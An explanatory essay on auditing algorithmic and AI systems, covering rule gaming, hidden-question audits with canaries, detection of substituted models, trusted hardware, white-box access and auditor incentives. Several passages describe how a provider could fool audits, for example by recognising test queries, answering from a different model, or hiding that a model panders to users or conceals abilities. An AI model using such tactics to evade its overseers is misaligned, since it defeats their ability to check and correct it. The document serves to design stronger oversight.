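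The model behind the rule can be illustrated with a single behaviour. Suppose the rule adds β points for each text, and sending Δ extra texts takes effort equivalent to losing cΔ²/2 points. The person does best by sending β/c extra texts, which adds β²/c points to the score. If β is 3 and c is 0.1, the person sends 30 extra texts and raises the score by 90 points. If c is 3, as it might be for a behaviour that is harder to change, the person does it only one extra time and raises the score by 3 points.

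If everyone inflated their score by exactly 90 points, the lender could subtract 90 from every score and lose nothing. The damage comes from differences between people. In Kenya, those who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to change their behaviour, so a high score partly reflected that skill. Halving the weight on texts would cut the inflation to a quarter, or 22.5 points, but would also use less of the information that texts contain. The rule balances these effects by choosing α and β to minimise the average of

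(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

where x is the person's natural behaviour, y is the correct decision and α is a constant. A standard rule leaves out the β/c term, because it assumes that people will not react.

The experiment is good evidence that a rule can withstand some disclosure, because real people tried to beat it for money. But some of the original predictions were poor. In the earlier version, a rule based on three kinds of phone use explained less than 2 percent of the variation in income, though it predicted overall phone activity much better. Participants also had only a week for each challenge. The researchers partly made up for this by discussing with them beforehand how to change each behaviour, but a firm may have years to find better ways.

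A regulator could estimate how hard it is for banks to game its screen by hiring specialists to try, as companies hire hackers to test their security. It could hardly pay the banks themselves to do this. If a screen built using these estimates stayed nearly as effective after disclosure, the regulator could explain its scores to firms, and the case for secrecy would be weaker.

### Revising the rule

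Many organisations combine secrecy with regular retraining. Björkegren and colleagues, like Perdomo and colleagues, doubt that this process always reaches a stable point, because each new version accounts only for how people gamed the last one.

A simulation by He covers the revision of a public rule. In each simulated market, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, ranging from exceeding the legal requirement to openly breaking the law. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies pay, and copy profitable competitors. When a precise, machine-readable rule replaced an ambiguous one, the share of firms just inside the legal line rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and an index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202.

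A precise rule also makes conduct easier to measure, which can make firms appear to cluster near the line even if their conduct has not changed. Each firm's actual conduct was therefore recorded separately from what the regulator observed. In the regulator's data, the share of firms near the line rose from 0.281 to 0.403, almost three times the actual increase. A regulator that digitised a rule and then saw more firms near the line could easily overestimate how much they had changed their conduct.

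Routine updating hardly affected clustering near the limit. The simulated regulator changed the limit and the audit rate when it saw more harm or more firms near the limit. This reduced harm slightly, to 0.194, but the share of firms just inside the limit fell by only 0.002, which could be chance. Many firms moved to the new limit. A regulator that itself learned by trial and error did better on both measures, but it changed the rules far more, which would seriously burden firms trying to comply.

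Another design added two features to routine updating. Random variation in the audit margins made it harder for firms to judge how close to the limit was safe, and a backstop triggered action when a firm appeared to be causing harm, even if it was inside the limit. Compared with leaving the precise rule unchanged, this reduced the share of firms just inside the line by 0.032 and harm by 0.025, on the same audit budget. He then removed the features one at a time, in a smaller set of runs:

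| Design | Share of firms just inside the line | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop and random margins | 0.383 | 0.177 |
| Backstop only | 0.389 | 0.179 |
| Random margins only | 0.397 | 0.197 |
| Neither, but a third more audits | 0.408 | 0.196 |

The backstop accounts for most of the reduction in harm. Removing it raised harm by 0.020, while removing the randomness raised it by only 0.002. Randomness did somewhat more to keep firms away from the line.

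He chose the simulation's parameters, including the cost and harm of each strategy, rather than estimating them from a real industry. The results therefore show that precise rules can produce clustering under these assumptions, but not how much clustering they would produce in practice. The reduction in clustering also depends on the definition of "just inside". The reduction disappears when the band is almost twice as wide, partly because the wider band includes firms that comply by a larger margin.

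Although the audit budget was equal, the rate of interventions rose from 0.041 to 0.098, mostly because of the backstop. A regulator with 10,000 deployments would have to handle 980 interventions per period instead of 410. The backstop also assumes that the regulator can observe harm, even if imperfectly and late, which is hard when the harm is unlawful refusals by the bank's lending agents.

On fairness, He recommends that regulators randomize which firms they review but never hide what the law requires. A firm that triggers the backstop should receive notice and reasons, and be able to contest the decision. This would preserve most of the legal predictability that firms lose when the criteria are secret.

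### How many tests to run, and whether to announce it

Under EU law, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but a model trained on the data may still reflect it. *Machine unlearning* tries to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch. It usually makes the model somewhat worse, so a provider has a reason to do it badly. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models the resulting contest between a provider and an auditor.

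The provider chooses how thoroughly to delete, which the model expresses as a number ε. Zero means that no trace of the data remains, and higher values mean sloppier deletion. The auditor cannot observe ε, but chooses how many statistical tests, m, to run on the model. If any test fails, the provider pays a fine and has to redo the deletion. In the simplest version, the chance of catching the provider is

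1 − e^(−mε),

so it rises with more tests and with sloppier deletion.

Suppose the fine is 20 and each test costs the auditor 1. If ε is 0.1, the auditor does best by running about 7 tests, which catch the provider half the time. If ε is 0.5, the best number is between 4 and 5 tests, which catch the provider about 90 percent of the time. If ε is below 0.05, testing costs more than the fines would bring in, so the auditor runs no tests.

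When more people ask for deletion, thorough deletion does more damage to the model, so the provider deletes less thoroughly and violations become easier to detect. If fines are high and there are already many requests, the auditor can run fewer tests and still catch the provider more often. The auditor runs more tests as requests increase if fines are low.

A regulator should be careful about treating this as a reason to cut audits. The model's auditor values good deletion, but tests that the provider does not know about in advance cannot influence the provider's choice. The auditor therefore sets the number of tests by comparing their cost with the fines they bring in. Fewer tests may be best for its budget, but the provider deletes people's data less thoroughly than before. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model fits China, where fines are high and the 2025 rules call for less frequent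 audits. A government may reduce audits for many other reasons, so this is weak support for the model.

In the same model, an auditor that announces the number of tests before the provider acts always does better by its own standards, because it can now influence the provider. But the effect on compliance depends on what the auditor wants. If it cares mostly about revenue and costs, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the provider deletes less thoroughly. If it cares enough about deletion, it announces at least as many, and the provider deletes at least as thoroughly.

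Providers have to believe the announcement. Once a provider has prepared for ten tests, an auditor could save money by running only three, and a provider that expected this would not prepare for ten. A law or a fixed budget committing the auditor to all ten would help. Lin and colleagues also assume that the tests are independent, although they acknowledge several tests on the same model may miss the same violation. Their experiments used a small model that recognises handwritten digits, trained on 1,000 images, so the numbers do not carry over to large commercial models.

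An auditor can make this kind of disclosure and still keep the timing of tests random and the test cases hidden. For example, it can tell a provider to expect 50 tests a year without revealing when it will run them or whose deleted data it will look for.

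## Can auditors get evidence that the firm does not control?

Random timing and hidden test cases make it harder for a firm to prepare for an audit, but the firm still produces most of what the auditor reads. An auditor can look for evidence that is harder for the firm to influence. The table starts with the kind of evidence that the firm controls most.

| Evidence | What the auditee can do to it | What it may miss |
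|---|---|---|
| The firm's own report | Choose the wording, the measures and the omissions | Anything the firm would rather not mention |
| The system's logs | Decide what to record, or stop recording | Actions outside the log |
| Answers to an auditor's queries | Recognise the test, or answer from another version | Faults that no query triggers |
| Inspection of the model and its data | Choose which version to open | How customers use the system |
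| Records held by others | Change its dealings with them, or collude | Whatever they have no reason to record |
| Harm observed in the world | Discourage complaints, or move the harm elsewhere | Victims who don't know they are victims |

Evidence near the bottom of the table is harder to fake, but it isn't always more useful. Ecuadorian firms matched the revenue reported by third parties, then claimed extra costs that nobody else had recorded. Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's cars without the company's help, but only after the cars had been on sale for years. Auditors will therefore keep relying on logs, queries and inspections, and much recent research is about making these harder to manipulate.

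*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system, because the answers are concrete evidence about the system itself. It says these results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the system treats the auditor like any other customer.

### An audit with hidden questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to query a provider that would like to cheat. Their method uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. For the bank's lending agents, it would work as follows:

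1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large set of candidate cases, such as 2,000 invented loan applications.
2. The bank runs its agents on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short digest of the table, which reveals no answers but commits the bank to them.
3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random. To look up an answer, it sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single one that marks the column it wants. The bank multiplies its table by this list without being able to read it, and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt.
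4. The auditor checks a proof that the answers came from the original table, then compares the two groups' approval rates.

The bank never learns which 400 answers the auditor read, and the auditor learns nothing about the other 1,600.

In the earlier example, where the bank knew all 400 test applications, changing two answers hid a difference of one percentage point. With 2,000 candidates, half from each group, each change moves the difference by only a tenth of a point, so hiding one point takes ten changes. If the true difference were six points and the limit five, ten changes would bring the whole set down to the limit, but the bank would still fail about half the time because the difference in a random sample may be larger than in the whole set. To pass more reliably, it would have to make more changes. Removing the difference entirely would take 60.

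The auditor also needs a way to notice false answers. It includes some *canaries*, applications whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier through the bank's public service. The chance of catching the bank is

1 − (1 − qm/N)^k,

where m of the N answers are false, k is the number of canaries, and q is the chance that the bank fails to recognise a canary. If k is 50 and q is 0.8, the auditor catches a bank that changes 2 of 400 answers 18 percent of the time, and one that changes 60 of 2,000 answers 70 percent of the time.

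A larger candidate set helps only by making the bank overcorrect. The chance of detection depends on the share of candidates changed, and ten changes in 2,000 are the same share as two in 400.

This explains why the experiments show a modest improvement. Godinot and colleagues simulated providers that wanted to hide half of an unfair difference, using data on credit card defaults, criminal risk scores and hateful posts. With 50 canaries, hiding the questions raised the chance of detection from 68 to 90 percent in the best case and from 1.5 to 2.8 percent in the worst. The published figures imply that the simulated provider removed half of the difference when it knew the questions and all of it when it did not, which meant falsifying about twice the share of answers. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could falsify fewer answers.

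The lookups themselves take little time. With a table of 128 kibibytes, which could in principle hold a million yes-or-no answers, each takes about a millisecond, so 400 would take less than half a second. With a table of 8 gibibytes, each takes 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the initial preparation of the table. The bank also has to run its agents on 1,600 applications that the auditor will never read, which could be expensive if the agents spend several minutes on each.

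A more serious weakness is that the bank commits to answers rather than to a model. It knows all 2,000 applications, so it could answer every one with a fairer system than the one it uses for customers, and only the canaries could expose this. The candidates must also resemble real applicants, or the bank could pass while treating real ones unfairly. Running the bank's model on encrypted questions would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow for now.

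### Fairness figures without the personal data

An auditor who wants to compare real applicants by ethnic origin needs data on their origin, which the firm often doesn't have. By default, EU data protection law bans processing such data, and a job applicant's consent rarely counts as freely given when the employer asks for it. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting bias.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) reads this exception as covering only data used to train, validate and test a system, not data used to monitor it after release. The paper proposes *multiparty computation*, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data.

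After applicants learn whether they got the job, the job site sends them to a page run by an independent third party, where they may state their ethnic origin or decline. The third party turns each answer into a code and uses a random number to split it into two numbers that add up to the code. If the code is 3 and the random number is 58, the employer receives 61, and the third party keeps −58 and deletes the original code. Nobody can work out the code from either number alone. People who decline get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who took part. The two parties can then compute, for example, how many people in each group reached an interview, without either seeing anyone's code.

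InfoJobs, a Spanish job site with staff among the paper's co-authors, ran a trial version on 1.78 million applications from the first half of 2024. The trial took about 46 minutes, which is good evidence that the calculation is practical at this scale. But InfoJobs simulated the third party on its own computers and used age and gender, which users had already given it, so the trial did not test whether applicants would tell an outside body their ethnic origin.

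The design also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and do not collude. That may be enough to protect applicants' privacy, but it is not enough for an audit, because the employer supplies the scores and hiring outcomes. If it supplied false ones, the result would be false even if the computers calculated it correctly.

Small samples make the results imprecise even if everyone is honest. If 40 members of a group take part and 20 percent of them reach an interview, the margin of error is about 12 points in either direction. InfoJobs also had no agreed threshold for when the system should raise an alarm, because discrimination is judged case by case under EU law, with no fixed numerical limit.

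### Is this the model that customers use?

An auditor may examine one model while customers use another. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study of services that offered Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable models. The study found that a third of them served models that differed from the published weights.

*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by how it answers questions at the edge of its knowledge, where it tends to repeat the same mistakes. In a test on 16 services, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 control comparisons. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 services on six resale platforms, mostly ones that advertised expensive closed models.

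*CertClaim* (2026) objects that existing tests compare a service with a single reference set-up, so they may wrongly flag a provider that has only changed its standing instructions or settings. *KBF* had no such false alarms in 30 trials across six set-ups, but real providers use many more set-ups. A regulator could use the same kind of test to compare the version it audited with the service customers get.

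Secure hardware can provide a stronger link. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the provider loads its encrypted model into such an area and the auditor loads its encrypted tests. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that ties the result to codes computed from the model and the tests. When a customer later uses the service, the hardware checks that the model has the same code, runs it only if it does, and signs each answer.

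The prototype produced 1.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the same model on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer hardware could cut the cost gap to about five times. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have broken this kind of hardware protection before. For the lending agents, the sealed package would have to include the bank's instructions and filters as well as the model.

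### Access beyond queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should be able to look inside the model. An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent, because nobody can try every input. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, and retrain a copy to see whether a harmful ability the developer suppressed comes back.

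They give the example of examining a model's internal state to test whether it panders to users' politics. If an auditor cannot tell from that state whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Auditors could use the same method to check whether the lending agents' model encodes an applicant's ethnic origin. Finding that it does would not prove discrimination, since a model may contain that information without using it in its decisions.

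Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. These can reveal problems that no outsider would think to test for.

Firms worry that such access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which others might misuse. In 2021 Google told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, but Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They propose letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors already work under confidentiality rules. A developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies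 try to recruit them.

The worry still has some basis. An auditor could use the results of certain analyses to reconstruct the weights, so somebody would have to settle disputes over particular requests. Officials also leak information, as the KPMG case suggests.

More access does not always improve an audit. The auditing agents in AuditBench did best with tools that only exchanged messages with the model. The case for inside access is strongest when auditors are looking for dangerous abilities that a model may hide, and weaker when they are checking loan refusals, which they can count.

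### When the auditee pays the auditor

Good evidence is of little use if the auditor has a reason to ignore it. Highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

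Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers

- assigned auditors at random;
- paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning;
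- in the second year, paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers'.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. The bunching just under the limit therefore came mostly from auditors inventing numbers, not from plants controlling their emissions precisely. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

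The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more violations under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. The reduction was clearest for water. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Honest audits probably changed these plants' conduct most because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

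Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, which probably depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, auditors might have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus worked, but the researchers did not assign it separately. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers.

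3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the state regulator approved the experiment's design and joined the study team, which suggests officials can accept such a reform. The EU's Digital Services Act still requires platforms to pay for their own yearly audits.

Rechecking AI audits would be cheap, since software could resubmit a random fifth of an auditor's test applications. But the engineers in Gujarat typically came about ten days after the auditor, and an AI provider may update its agents in that time. The regulator would need both tests to use the same version, or it could blame an honest auditor for differences caused by the update.

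### Public or private auditors

A public body does not depend on the firm it audits for its next contract, but it may have too few staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems for high-risk industries in the United States. Government bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, and the risks to outsiders were large or poorly understood. In aviation, they help to design the audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors check the security information and officials check the auditors.

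Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and that private firms do most other audits under public oversight. They estimate that the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for this. They describe who does the auditing and assume that a good match between auditor and industry makes audits effective, so their comparison doesn't show that these arrangements work best.

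Under this division of labour, a public body would examine the general-purpose model behind the bank's agents, and private auditors would test the agents at thousands of deployers. The Gujarat results suggest that the regulator should choose and pay those auditors and repeat some of their tests.

Public auditors make mistakes as well. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition for years without comparing its accuracy across demographic groups. NIST made that comparison in 2019, after outside researchers published the Gender Shades audit, and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

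### Outside researchers and whistleblowers

Raji and colleagues credit academics, journalists and campaigners with many of the most important findings about harmful algorithms. Some of these findings led to lawsuits, recalls and redesigns. The firm does not choose these outsiders, and they can pursue questions that neither the firm nor the regulator thought to ask. But they usually have less access. The Digital Services Act reserves its special data access for academic researchers, which leaves out most journalists and campaign groups.

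Firms can also use an outsider's method for their own purposes. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, claimed to be 100 percent accurate for all demographic groups under a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. This claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected people's photographs.

Employees know more than outsiders, but the firm has power over them. Raji and colleagues report that Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. A firm's internal audit can therefore find a problem that the regulator never learns about.

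A whistleblower can get such findings out. Internal documents are valuable because staff write them for colleagues, not for an auditor. Reuters learned from such documents why Meta's search results looked so clean. A regulator's software could search leaked files quickly or run new tests based on a tip. But the firm can respond by writing less down. An employee may also misunderstand a decision or hold a grudge, so the regulator still has to check what it receives.

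Whistleblowers may also become scarcer as AI agents take over more work. When a bank uses human staff to refuse loans unlawfully, many people could witness it. If agents make the decisions, perhaps only a few engineers at the bank or the software company will see the pattern. Protection from retaliation matters more when so few people could report a problem, and it would have to cover the software company's staff as well as the bank's.
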